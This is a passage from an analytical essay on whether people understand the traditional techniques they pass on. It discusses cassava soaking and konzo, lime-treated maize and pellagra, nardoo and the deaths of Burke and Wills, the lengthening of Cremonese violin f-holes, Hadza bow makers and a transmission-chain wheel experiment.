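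It is harder to say how much of the disease is due to short soaking. Drought makes cassava plants produce much more cyanide, as *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* explains, so the usual number of nights may no longer be enough. War can cut processing short, and thieves may take flour that families have already made safe. Such crises also leave people with little else to eat. Because several things change at once, an outbreak does not isolate the effect of short soaking. The chemistry gives a separate reason to think that soaking for fewer nights leaves more poison in the food, but it cannot determine how many cases this causes.

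Diet affects the risk of konzo. During outbreaks in Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, people of the same ethnic group who lived five kilometres from the worst-hit villages had almost no konzo. They lived near the sea, Lake Victoria, forests or towns, and ate more protein. The body needs sulphur to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, and gets much of it from the amino acids in protein. A soaking time that is safe for a family that eats fish may therefore be too short for one that eats almost nothing but cassava.

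The same point complicates the Tukanoan case. Henrich observes that American societies that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning, and he credits their processing. The foods they eat with their bread could also help protect them. A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, suggests, only as a guess, that Tukanoans have also evolved a better ability to clear cyanide from the body.

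Konzo also fits Henrich's account imperfectly. The mother he imagines drops steps because she has reasoned that they are unnecessary, but the African families who shorten the process often know that they shouldn't. A reader of Mercier and Morin's article quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who traced an outbreak of paralysis in 1981 to cassava. Everyone in the area had always known that the roots needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying very high prices for processed cassava, and farmers sold all they had. They came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields.

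Konzo is also easier to notice than the slow damage Henrich describes, since it arrives suddenly and often affects several people in one season, and cooks seem to respond to it. Researchers have taught women in konzo areas a "wetting method", which involves mixing cassava flour with water and spreading it out so that more of the remaining cyanide escapes. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where new cases appeared every year, 68 to 94% of households adopted it. In two Mozambican villages with normal rainfall and few or no new cases, only 30 to 40% did, and in a third village, even fewer did. *Use of the wetting method* attributes the difference to the lack of visible disease. The figures support Henrich in one respect, because a precaution seems less worthwhile once nobody is falling ill. But instructors told the women what the method was for, so the figures do not show what they would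 have worked out alone.

Harm to children's thinking is closer to the hidden damage in Henrich's argument. Otherwise healthy schoolchildren in konzo areas do worse on cognitive tests than children elsewhere, according to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, and the damage may begin as early as the age of one, when they move from breast milk to cassava porridge. Konzo areas are also poor and short of food, so cyanide may not account for the whole difference. A mother has no practical way to connect her child's slower learning with soaking the cassava for one night too few.

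African cooks who use bitter cassava have at least the second grade of knowledge about its immediate dangers. The Malawian names and Rosling's recollection are good evidence that people know processing makes the roots safe, but they don't show whether people know what the last night of soaking adds.

### Lime, ash and the niacin in maize

Cooks in Mexico and Central America boil maize in water with mineral lime or wood ash. They leave the grain to steep, rinse away the loosened hulls and grind the rest into dough. The process is called nixtamalisation, from Nahuatl words for ashes and maize dough.

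Maize contains niacin, but most of it is chemically bound to larger molecules in the grain, and human digestion releases little of it. Lime and ash make the cooking water alkaline, which breaks those bonds and frees the vitamin. The body can also make niacin from tryptophan, an amino acid found in protein, but maize has little of that either. A person who eats untreated maize with plenty of milk, meat or beans can stay healthy, but someone who eats little besides untreated maize is likely to become deficient in niacin. Katz, Hediger and Valleroy argued in *Traditional maize processing techniques in the new world* (*Science*, 1974) that traditional alkali processing improves the nutritional quality of maize.

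Tortilla makers have other reasons to use lime. It softens the tough hulls so that they rub off, makes the grain easier to grind by hand, and helps the ground maize hold together as dough. Untreated wet meal tends to crumble and is hard to shape into a thin flat bread. A cook can notice all of this on the same day, without knowing that food contains vitamins.

Cooks seem to pay attention to these effects, because they vary the recipe to suit the grain. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Processing of whole maize*, they use less lime and a shorter cooking time for freshly harvested maize than for old, dry grain. This adjustment makes sense if they are trying to soften hard grain, but would be odd if they were simply following a fixed recipe, which would prescribe the same amount every time.

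Cooks also lose part of the maize when they turn it into dough. In a 1958 study of rural housewives, the loss was 17.1% of the solid matter in white maize and 15.4% in yellow maize, according to FAO's *Chemical changes*. Some of this is hull that the cook wants to remove, but people who are short of food would hardly give up about a sixth of their grain unless custom was very strong or the better dough was worth it to them.

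Traditional cooks thus have the second grade of knowledge about hulls and dough. They cannot have known about niacin, which scientists linked to human diet only in the twentieth century. They could in principle have noticed that people who skipped the lime fell ill, but only in a community where some people did skip it. The evidence for what cooks know comes mainly from what they do, and is weaker than interviews about why they do it. A later section discusses the separate question of whether freeing niacin was ever the function of the lime.

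### Maize without the lime

Europeans adopted maize without the alkaline treatment used in the Americas, as the food-history site Eccentric Culinary notes. Farmers were growing maize in Seville by 1498, according to *Maize as a Food*, and the crop soon spread through Europe, Africa and Asia. It yielded three or four times as much as older staples such as wheat and tolerated many climates, so poor families came to depend on it.

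Pellagra followed in several places where the poor lived largely on maize, including northern Spain, northern Italy and, much later, the southern United States. The disease begins with rough, inflamed skin and diarrhoea, and can lead to dementia and death. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described it in the 1730s. Many doctors long blamed mouldy grain or an infection. In the 1910s and 1920s, the American public-health doctor Joseph Goldberger showed that poor diet was the cause, and in 1937 researchers identified niacin as the missing nutrient.

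Doctors therefore took about two hundred years to find the cause of a disease they could see, in patients whose diet they knew. A single household would have had far less chance of finding it. Of the three foods, maize probably best supports Henrich's claim that the benefit of a processing step can be almost impossible to discover in ordinary life.

The European case also shows how a hidden benefit can be lost when the noticeable benefit that came with it no longer matters. Europeans had little use for a step that made hand-grinding easier and tortillas less crumbly, because they already had mills that could grind dry maize, hulls and all, and they cooked the meal as porridge or baked it into thick bread. Mexican cooks who cared only about good dough also got the niacin. Italian cooks could make good polenta without the step, and they couldn't have told from the porridge that they weren't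 getting the niacin.

Pellagra, like konzo, required both a badly prepared staple and a diet with little else in it. Many wealthier Europeans ate maize that had not been treated with lime and came to no harm, because they also ate meat and dairy products. The lime treatment provides a margin of safety that matters most to people who are poor.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

Henrich's third food is nardoo, and its best-known victims are supposed to be the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills. Nardoo is a small fern with clover-like leaves that grows on Australian mudflats after rain. When it dies it leaves hard, pea-sized spore cases, which Aboriginal people in the desert gathered, pounded into flour and ate, especially in droughts. Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023) reprints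 a chapter in which the anthropologist Philip Clarke describes the work of preparing it. The tapping of stones went on far into the night, and the Diyari language had a word for the lament of women who were "always-pounding".

Burke, Wills and John King had crossed Australia to the Gulf of Carpentaria and returned to Cooper Creek in April 1861, exhausted and short of food. In early May the Yandruwandha, who lived along that part of the creek, fed them fish and nardoo bread. When the explorers asked how nardoo grew, they received more bread. Phoenix (2017), in *More like a picnic party*, explains that preparing nardoo was women's work, and that the Yandruwandha would have treated the men as guests without teaching them to prepare it.

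Wills had seen the spore cases but looked for them on trees. On 17 May the explorers found the cases on the ground, and they began collecting them a few days later. At first they boiled them. Then they found a pounding stone in an abandoned shelter and mixed the nardoo with their remaining wheat flour. By mid-June they were living on nardoo alone, each eating 600 to 750 grams a day. Wills wrote that it satisfied his appetite but that he could not understand why it did him no good, since it passed through him almost unchanged. He and Burke were dead by early July.

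King joined a Yandruwandha band, which gave him prepared nardoo and sometimes fish. He had lived with the band for about eight weeks when a relief party found him in September. He was badly wasted, though he said he had been growing stronger. He had lasting nerve damage, which Clarke attributes to a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), and he died at 33.

### The thiaminase explanation

Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine. Too little thiamine leads to beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. In 1982 Bergin proposed that Burke and Wills had died of beriberi, and in 1994 the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary independently reached the same conclusion. All three argued that the explorers would have been safer preparing nardoo the Yandruwandha way. This has become a popular story about the danger of ignoring traditional knowledge.

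As Phoenix points out, the two accounts disagree about how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo. Bergin thought the Yandruwandha destroyed the enzyme by baking nardoo into bread, and that the explorers' fatal mistake was drinking it as raw porridge. Earl and McCleary argued that the enzyme resists heat, so baking would not help much. They thought the Yandruwandha made it less active by grinding nardoo with plenty of water, and that the explorers' fatal mistake was baking it like European flour.

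Accounts of how the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo differ, even among people who knew them. Alfred Howitt, who led the relief party that found King, wrote that the women cleaned the spore cases, pounded them between stones and baked the flour as cakes. Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of Yandruwandha, described people crushing nardoo, rocking it in a wooden dish and eating it with water. Phoenix concludes that they ate it both ways, and the explorers' journals record gifts of both bread and porridge. Near Swan Hill, in Victoria, an observer saw people roast the spore cases before pounding them, a step that neither Howitt nor Kerwin mentions.

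Phoenix also finds problems with Bergin's evidence for how toxic the explorers' nardoo was. The very high thiaminase levels in that evidence came from leaves, which the men did not eat. Bergin suggested that the expedition's grazing animals had made the plants more poisonous, but Burke and Wills collected their nardoo more than 50 kilometres away. Bergin also gave February to May as the most dangerous months, but the men ate most of their nardoo in June.

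Ordinary starvation could explain much of what happened. A chemist who analysed a small sample of nardoo in 1985 found only 128 kilocalories per 100 grams. At that rate, the explorers' daily portions supplied roughly 770 to 960 kilocalories, and each man would have needed about 2.2 kilograms a day. One small sample is thin evidence, but the estimate fits Wills's complaint that he felt full while growing weaker. Edwin Welch, the relief party's surveyor, who found King, also describes nardoo as indigestible and poor in nutrients in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, but suggests that this would matter less alongside the other foods that local people ate.

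Phoenix accepts that the men lacked thiamine and that nardoo may have made the deficiency worse. He doubts that the deficiency killed them, because Wills had a low pulse and stayed clear-headed until the end, and neither fits severe beriberi well. Cold weather, exhaustion and hunger also played a part. King's survival does not favor one explanation over another, because joining the Yandruwandha changed both how his nardoo was prepared and what he ate with it.

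Two other members of the expedition had already lived on nardoo. In late 1860 Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson ran out of supplies while carrying dispatches, and an Aboriginal tracker called Dick left them in the care of local people. According to Clarke, they survived for weeks on a small daily amount of nardoo flour, and a rescuer found Lyons baking it into cakes. Nardoo can evidently keep people alive for a time, but the comparison with Burke and Wills is loose because Lyons and McPherson started in better health and their ordeal was shorter.

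The evidence of what the cooks knew is weaker for nardoo than for cassava or maize. The women knew that the plant became food only after preparation, and the reason for pounding it is obvious because the cases are hard. Nobody seems to have recorded whether they thought badly prepared nardoo was harmful, or which step they believed made it safe.

Kerwin did mention one rule that looks like an opaque feature. He said people ate the porridge with a mussel shell, not with a leaf or a piece of bark. Earl and McCleary suggest a chemical reason for the rule. The enzyme needs certain other compounds to act, and plant material could supply them. People may also have used the shell simply because it made a better spoon.

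## The sound holes of violins

Changes in violin design are much easier to trace than the changes Aboriginal cooks made to their nardoo recipes over the centuries, which nobody recorded. Hundreds of old violins survive, often with a known maker and date, so researchers can measure how a feature changed from one workshop to the next and calculate how each change affected the sound.

In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (2015), Nia, Jain and colleagues examine how the sound holes of violins and earlier bowed instruments changed. Fiddles of the tenth century had plain round holes. Lyras of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had half-moons, and rebecs, another family of bowed instruments, had c-shaped holes that grew more slender over time. By the sixteenth century, makers in Cremona, Italy, were cutting the pair of f-shaped holes that violins still have. The researchers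 conclude that each new shape let the instrument radiate more power at its lowest resonance, and that ordinary carving errors could have produced the variation in shape.

### The air inside the body

The air in a violin resonates like the air in a bottle when someone blows across the neck. Air in the holes moves in and out, and the air behind it acts as a spring. Acoustics Today (2016) compares the instrument to a bass-reflex loudspeaker, in which a cone radiates sound directly and a vent strengthens the low notes. The wooden body corresponds to the cone and the f-holes to the vent. If the body were rigid, the frequency of this air resonance would be

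*f* = (*c*/2π) √(*C*/*V*)

where *c* is the speed of sound, *V* is the volume of air in the body, and *C* is the conductance of the holes, a measure of how readily air flows through them under a given pressure. Real violins flex. When Nia and colleagues clamped a violin's front and back and then released them, the resonance fell by about 6%, or roughly a semitone, to somewhere near the pitch of the second-lowest string.

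The conductance of a round hole in thin wood equals its diameter, so doubling its area raises the conductance by only 41%. The middle of the hole contributes little because the air moves fastest near the edge. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Study reveals the accidental origins of the violin*, Nicholas Makris, the engineer who led the research, compares this to the strong wind at the edges of a tall building.

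The round sound hole of a lute contains a carved lattice called a rosette. Nia (2010), in *Acoustic Function of Sound Hole Design in Musical Instruments*, compared six traditional rosettes of the same outer diameter and found that their resonances differed by less than a third of a semitone. A lute maker could carve almost any pattern without much affecting the air resonance, so rosettes were probably mainly decorative.

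### A round hole and a narrow one of equal area

The physicist Lord Rayleigh worked out the conductance of an elliptical hole in the nineteenth century:

*C* = π*a*/*K*

Here *a* is half the length of the ellipse, and *K* depends only on the ellipse's proportions. *K* is π/2 for a circle and rises slowly as the ellipse gets narrower. A round hole 2 cm across and an elliptical one 6 cm long and two-thirds of a centimetre wide both have an area of about 3.14 cm².

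| | Round hole | Narrow ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of edge | 6.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
| *K* | 1.57 | 3.59 |
| Conductance | 2.0 cm | 2.6 cm |

The narrow hole has nearly twice as much edge but only 31% more conductance. The study's main acoustic result, that conductance is proportional to edge length, therefore holds only for holes of the same shape. Nia and colleagues write it as *C* = *αL*, where *L* is the edge length and *α* depends on the shape. Doubling every dimension of a hole leaves *α* unchanged, so *L* and *C* both double. A pair of f-holes has about three times as much edge as round holes of the same total area, but only about 1.5 times the conductance.

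The power radiated around the resonance rises faster than the conductance. For a flexible violin, the study estimates that this power grows roughly as *C* to the power 1.7. The ellipse would therefore radiate about 59% more power than the round hole, and f-holes about twice as much as the round hole (1.5 to the power 1.7 is 2.0). The simulation company COMSOL repeated the airflow calculation on its own violin model and got a conductance ratio of 1.51. That supports the arithmetic, but COMSOL used a similar flow equation and took the exponent of 1.7 from the original study.

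Makers could also get more edge from the same area by cutting several small holes. *Sound Hole Sound* (2015) describes tests on a banjo rim with one to eight holes of equal total area. In theory, eight holes infinitely far apart would produce √8, or about 2.8, times the sound pressure of a single hole. Holes close together gain less because they interfere with each other's airflow. On a typical Cremonese violin, this interference reduces the conductance of the two f-holes by about 7%.

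The doubling of power was calculated, not measured on medieval fiddles. Nia and colleagues put each historical hole shape, at a fixed area, into a model of a 1703 Stradivari violin. Real rebecs and fiddles also had different bodies from violins, and *Imitation, Genetic Lineages, and Time Influenced the Morphological Evolution of the Violin* notes that the effects of such differences on an instrument's sound are hard to separate.

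Nia's earlier thesis explained the same sequence of shapes differently, comparing holes with the same resonance frequency instead of the same area. On that comparison, f-holes need only half the opening of round holes and spread the resonance over a wider range of notes. The thesis suggested that makers benefited from removing less wood and from not having to place the resonance as precisely. The order of the shapes fits both explanations, so it cannot by itself show which benefit the f-hole was selected for.

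### Two centuries of Cremonese violins

The evidence is more detailed for the later period. Nia and colleagues gathered the f-hole lengths of 470 violins that the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families made between about 1560 and 1745. The holes became roughly 30% longer, and they estimate that this alone raised the power at the air resonance by about 58%. The estimate rises to about 60% when it includes changes in wood thickness, body height and air volume, though they had these measurements for only 110 violins. Thicker backs made the next largest contribution, about half that of the longer holes.

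These powers are also calculated. After the researchers adjusted their model to fit the resonance frequencies of 26 surviving violins, its average frequency for each workshop was within about 1% of the measured average. This is good evidence that the model gives the right pitch for the resonance, but it does not directly test the predicted power.

Longer holes also raise the pitch of the resonance, sometimes too far. When acousticians enlarged the area of a three-quarter-size violin's f-holes by nearly 87%, its D string sounded stronger but its lowest string became much weaker, because the resonance had moved up by about two semitones. Cremonese makers avoided this problem, knowingly or not, by gradually making violins that held more air, which kept the resonance within about a semitone of the usual pitch.

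### Selection among carving errors

A maker who copies an f-hole with a knife never reproduces it exactly. In MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*, Makris estimates the error at about 2%. In the study's model, a workshop chooses its next pattern from a pool of its own recent violins. If makers prefer the more powerful violins, holes accidentally cut slightly too long will tend to be copied, and the average length will rise even if nobody intends it to.

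Nia and colleagues calculated how fast a feature could change in this way:

*E* = (average of the largest value among *N* violins − average value) / *T*

*N* is the number of violins in the pool, and *T* is the time between one generation of copies and the next, taken to be a tenth of a year. Suppose the copying errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. The longer of two f-holes will then exceed the average by about 1.1%, on average. Using the longer one as the pattern ten times a year would lengthen the holes by about 11% annually. They actually lengthened by 30% over 185 years, or about 0.14% a year. Even if a workshop had chosen a new pattern just once a year, its f-holes could have lengthened eight times as fast as that.

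The study also sets a higher limit of one standard deviation per generation, or about 20% a year in this example, and attributes any faster change to planning. No rate before the nineteenth century came near either limit. Both were exceeded by the radically different sound holes that Félix Savart and François Chanot, who were scientists and not professional violin makers, gave their violins in 1817 and 1819. Their planning is well documented, so the test classified both designs correctly. Neither design caught on. Their holes had about a third less edge than f-holes and, according to the model, radiated 23% and 17% less power.

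### Slow change and intention

The test can detect a sudden redesign but not slow, deliberate change. A family that added one millimetre to a 70-millimetre f-hole every ten years to make its violins louder would have produced almost exactly the observed average. Nia and colleagues accept this and conclude that makers either planned changes no larger than their usual errors or relied on errors alone. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, goes further, arguing that variation and selection are more likely than premeditation to have produced the modern violin. The rates cannot support that claim, because they fit both explanations.

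They are not strong evidence of selection either. Suppose a workshop made ten violins a year for 185 years, copying each from the one before, with no preference for long or short holes. Random errors of 2% per copy would accumulate over the 1,850 copies to a standard deviation of about 86% (2% × √1,850), far more than the observed 30% change. Random error could therefore have produced a change this large, although it would be as likely to shorten the holes as to lengthen them. The real lengths varied much less than this workshop's would, which suggests that makers kept returning to a fixed pattern.

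Stewart Pollens, a specialist in historical instruments, makes a similar point in his reply to the study, published in the violin magazine *The Strad*. He says that Cremonese makers followed strict proportional rules, and that Antonio Stradivari positioned and shaped his f-holes with templates and drafting instruments. A template stops errors from accumulating because the maker copies the same outline onto every violin. The family's f-holes can change only when someone makes a new template, which gives the maker an obvious opportunity to alter the design on purpose.

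Pollens also considers the long, open f-holes in the late work of Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" to be intentional departures from the norm, not slips of the knife. The rate test puts them within the range of carving error only because del Gesù could have reached them through many small steps, and it can't show that he did. A connoisseur's judgement of style doesn't prove intention either, but it draws on details of the individual violins that an average rate leaves out.

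### What makers could hear

Makers may have noticed that some violins were louder and tried to copy them. Makris agrees that they must have been listening and choosing good instruments to copy, but he told MIT "we can't say" whether they knew that slimmer holes helped. A maker with a good ear could have known that a violin was more powerful without knowing which of its features made it so. He would then have had the second grade of knowledge about the violin as a whole.

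However, the individual steps would have been very hard to hear. By the study's formula, a hole that is 2% too long raises the power at the air resonance by about 3.4%, or 0.15 decibels, while listeners can usually detect a difference of about one decibel. The whole Cremonese increase is only about two decibels. Differences in wood and carving would usually have hidden the effect of one slightly longer hole, so makers could have selected long holes by ear only as a weak tendency across many violins. The model is consistent with weak selection, since the observed rates require an average pool of only 1 to 1.12 violins, where 1 means no choice. Makers could have heard the difference more easily if they had tried much longer holes, but then the variation would have been deliberate.

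Loudness may not have been violin makers' main aim. Nia and colleagues suggest that violins flourished partly because ensembles and venues grew. Pollens replies that power became the priority only later, with large symphony orchestras and concert halls. When owners of old violins wanted more volume, repairers thinned the front and back, changed the angle of the neck and fitted new bridges, bass bars and strings, but they left the f-holes alone. This weakens the case that people had long been selecting f-holes for power, though a repairer might hesitate to recut such a visible part of a valuable violin.

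Appearance mattered as well. Pollens thinks that Savart's and Chanot's violins failed because their plain slots looked wrong, while the study points to their lower power. Either explanation fits both failures. The outline of the violin's body shows that fashion and copying can change an instrument without any acoustic benefit. Wasserman describes research by the plant biologist Daniel Chitwood, who found that most violins by famous makers fall into four groups by outline. Experts do not think these differences affect the sound much. Apprentices seem to have copied the peculiarities of their masters' designs, and customers may have preferred particular styles.

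Masters could also have taught apprentices the reasons for the shapes. The psychologist Miller, quoted in Iowa Now's *UI researchers study violin evolution via function and fancy*, stresses that generations of masters and apprentices worked closely together. Measurements of f-holes don't record what the makers said to each other, just as the canoe traits didn't record what carvers understood.

### Which violins survive

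The 470 violins are the ones that owners kept and researchers could find measurements for, so they are not a random sample of what the workshops made. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. If owners tended to discard quiet violins, the oldest group would have lost the most because it has existed the longest. The surviving early violins would be unusually powerful, and the true increase would be larger than the measured one. If collectors preserved early violins for their beauty or rarity, the bias could be smaller or reversed.

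The choice of makers is a more serious problem. The three families are famous today partly because people admire their violins, and a trend among them may not hold for violin making in general. Pollens says that much of the increase comes from the eccentric instruments del Gesù made in his last three or four years. He argues that if the graph included other makers and continued after del Gesù's death, it would show f-hole lengths returning to their earlier average. Makers have copied Stradivari more often than del Gesù, even though the late del Gesù violins are among the loudest. If Pollens is right about the later lengths, selection for power either stopped after 1745 or was never the main reason the holes grew.

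## What toolmakers understand: Hadza bows and a wheel experiment

Researchers can no longer ask the violin makers of Cremona what they knew about f-holes, but they can question people who still make traditional tools and watch volunteers improve an unfamiliar device. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed bow makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran the transmission-chain experiment mentioned earlier, in which volunteers tried to improve a wheel. Both teams tested rival explanations of how human technology became so effective.

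### Two accounts of where good tools come from

According to the "cognitive niche" account, people make good tools because they are good at working out causes and effects. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that people devise traps, weapons and ways of removing plant poisons by reasoning, then adjust them through trial and error. People can do this within their own lifetimes, whereas the defences of plants and animals, such as poison, armour and speed, change only as fast as a species evolves. Pinker takes the term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Tooby and Leda Cosmides call the underlying ability "improvisational intelligence".

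Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters lit a smoky fire at the mouth of a burrow, watched for smoke from its other entrances and sealed those with dirt. They dug several holes without finding the animal. One man then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker accepts that the hunters had learned some of these steps from earlier generations, but they improvised others.

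In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue instead that nobody is clever enough to invent the tools that even the simplest foraging societies need. They attribute such tools to cumulative cultural evolution and say that people often copy them without knowing why they work. The Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, for example, had no long pieces of strong, springy wood for their bows, only driftwood, horn and antler. A thicker bow is more powerful but more likely to break. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back and wide near the middle, with a backward curve, and lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches. A maker starting from scratch would have had to find a good combination of these features.

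This account claims that nobody could invent such tools alone, and that people can use and improve them without understanding them. The two claims need different evidence. Boyd and colleagues have good historical evidence that inventing such tools alone is hard. Sea ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition at King William Island in 1846, and all his men eventually died of starvation and scurvy, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his crew. In north-west Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older Polar Inuit who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them, and went without for about forty years until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived.

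Neither case shows that the people who had the knowledge lacked understanding. A kayak maker who knew exactly why each part mattered could have died in the epidemic, and that understanding could have been lost with him.

Copying does not automatically improve tools either. In the mathematical models that Boyd and colleagues describe, people can work out a solution for themselves or copy someone else, which takes less effort. Copiers do better than other people while copiers are rare. As they become common, more of them copy other copiers, and what they learn is more likely to be out of date when conditions change. Copying spreads until this disadvantage cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and the average person is then no better off than in a population where nobody copies.

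Copying does help if people imitate those who do best, as with the arrowheads. Boyd and colleagues imagine someone whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait holding the sinew. The nephew copies all three features, though only the plait makes a difference, so the better plait spreads and the other two features spread with it. Random changes to a bow's dimensions can also help if they are small, since a tiny one has about an even chance of improving the bow, while a large one will usually make it worse. Someone who inherits a fairly good bow can therefore find a better one by tinkering, which would hardly work for someone starting from scratch.

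Inventions can combine planning with luck. In 1824 a hunter in West Greenland, Jens Reimer, wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, but the kayak veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, then fastened a partly submerged board to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him but, embarrassed by their crude versions, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to work well. Over the next fifty years hunters refined the board into a keel. Boyd and colleagues rightly use the story to illustrate step-by-step improvement, but Reimer also knew what problem he was solving and had a sensible reason to try a rudder.

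The two accounts differ most clearly over what a maker should be able to explain. Pinker's account implies that at least some people understand how a tool works and share what they know. Boyd and colleagues expect that people often have no idea why a design includes a feature, or whether an alternative would be better. Their example is women in Fiji who avoid certain sea foods during pregnancy and so reduce their risk of poisoning. The women observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

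### Interviews with bow makers

More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat the Hadza eat. Boys as young as three imitate their elders' bow making. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 highly skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, and compared the answers with results from experiments and engineering research.

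One question was whether a higher draw weight, the force needed to pull the bow, would make the arrow faster, slower or leave its speed unchanged. A bow with a higher draw weight stores more energy and shoots a faster arrow, but it is harder to pull and puts more stress on the wood. Hadza bows are already hard to pull. When researchers tested ten Hadza archers, the average draw force was 311 newtons, about 70% of a man's body weight.

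Another question concerned brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the undrawn bow. Raising it shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow. Suppose that distance falls from 50 to 45 centimetres, and the force still rises steadily from zero to the same maximum. The bow then stores 10% less energy, and the arrow leaves about 5% more slowly. The ten archers' arrows averaged 45 metres per second, so the loss would be a little over 2 metres per second. An archer would struggle to see that difference, especially since his shots vary anyway.

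The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. They seemed to make some design choices to follow cultural norms rather than to get the best performance. A bow can therefore combine features its maker understands with features its maker does not. Makers may best understand the effects they can feel or see, but the interviews do not establish this. Harris and his colleagues planned to study further which parts of the technology people understand and how they learn about them.

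Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out, although earlier researchers had reported that the Hadza regard some men as especially skilled. This suggests that people can become good bow makers without gaining a fuller understanding of how bows work. The evidence is limited because everyone in the sample was already skilled. A 15-year-old could have been making bows for a decade, so men might learn most of what they know about cause and effect before the youngest age in the study. Including young boys would test this.

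A man might also correctly shorten a string when a bow feels wrong, but give the wrong answer when an interviewer asks how brace height affects bows in general. His knowledge would be real but specific to the bow he was handling.

Harris, Boyd and Wood conclude that a complex technology can evolve when people have incomplete causal knowledge. Their interviews show directly that people can keep making effective bows despite gaps in their knowledge. It is harder to establish whether the people who originally improved the design had the same gaps. They might have had reasons that their descendants forgot, as may have happened with the carved ends of Māori canoes.

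Archery seems to require some basic understanding. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that bow hunters must understand that a bent branch stores energy that can drive an arrow forward. A hunter can know this and still be wrong about brace height. Harris does not treat the two accounts as mutually exclusive, since his team also found important parts of the technology that makers were more likely to understand.

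### A wheel with four weights

The bow had already evolved by the time researchers asked the Hadza about it. Derex and colleagues wanted to measure understanding while a device was still improving, so they built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight of about 100 grams on each. The wheel rolled on its axle down a pair of rails about a metre long, sloping at 14 degrees. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴, or 20,736, possible configurations.

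The participants were students at French universities. Each student used a computer to choose positions for the weights, watched an experimenter set up and release the wheel, and saw its average speed. After five trials, the student took a test of understanding. The next student in the chain then received the last two configurations and their speeds. The researchers paid students according to the speed of their own wheels and of the next student's first two, so everyone had a reason to pass on good designs. The first version of the experiment had 14 chains of five people.

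Two physical quantities determine how quickly the wheel descends. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster:

*I* = Σ*mr*²

Here *m* is the mass of each part, *r* is its distance from the axis, and Σ means that the contributions of all the parts are added. The innermost position was 6.5 centimetres from the centre and the outermost about 37 centimetres. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight from the innermost to the outermost position multiplied its contribution by about 33.

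For a balanced wheel, ignoring friction, the energy equation shows why this affects speed:

*Mgh* = ½*Mv*² + ½*I*(*v*/*a*)²

The left side is the energy gravity supplies as a wheel of mass *M* drops through a height *h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term on the right is the energy of travelling at speed *v*, and the second is the energy of spinning on an axle of radius *a*. This axle was so thin that the wheel had to turn many times to cover a metre, so nearly all the energy went into spinning. Moving the weights inwards lowers *I*, so the wheel travels faster after the same drop.

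The other quantity is the position of the centre of mass, the point around which the wheel's mass balances. If the top and right-hand weights are farther out than the other two, this point lies above and to the right of the axle. The heavier side then falls as the wheel begins to turn, which helps the wheel get started. But moving weights outwards raises the moment of inertia. The best designs compromise between the two effects, for example by keeping every weight close to the axle except the top one.

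Derex and colleagues chose a wheel because its performance depends on real physics and earlier research had found that Western students understand wheels poorly. The wheel's performance depends on two quantities, while a bow has many more interacting dimensions. If students could not work out the wheel, they would be unlikely to do better with a bow.

### Faster wheels, flat scores

On their last trial, students in the first position built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour. By the fifth position the average had risen to 145.7, closing more than 70% of the gap to the maximum possible speed of about 154.

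In the test of understanding, students saw ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. Students in the first position scored an average of 4.60 out of 10, and those in the fifth scored 4.47. Guessing at random among the three answers would give an average of 3.33.

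Understanding scores fell by an estimated 0.04 points per position in the chain, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 0.34 to a gain of 0.25. With a gain of 0.25 per position, the fifth student would have scored a full point more than the first. A large improvement in understanding is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The students scored better than random guessing among the three answers, so Derex's statement in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "They had no clue about why it works" is too strong. The scores do suggest that students at the end of a chain built much better wheels than those at the beginning but understood them about equally well.

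Derex and colleagues showed that a chain of people can retain improvements, but not how much the handover between people contributed. They did not include anyone who made all 25 trials alone. Such a person might have improved the wheel just as much, or even more, by remembering every attempt.

### What happened when students passed on theories

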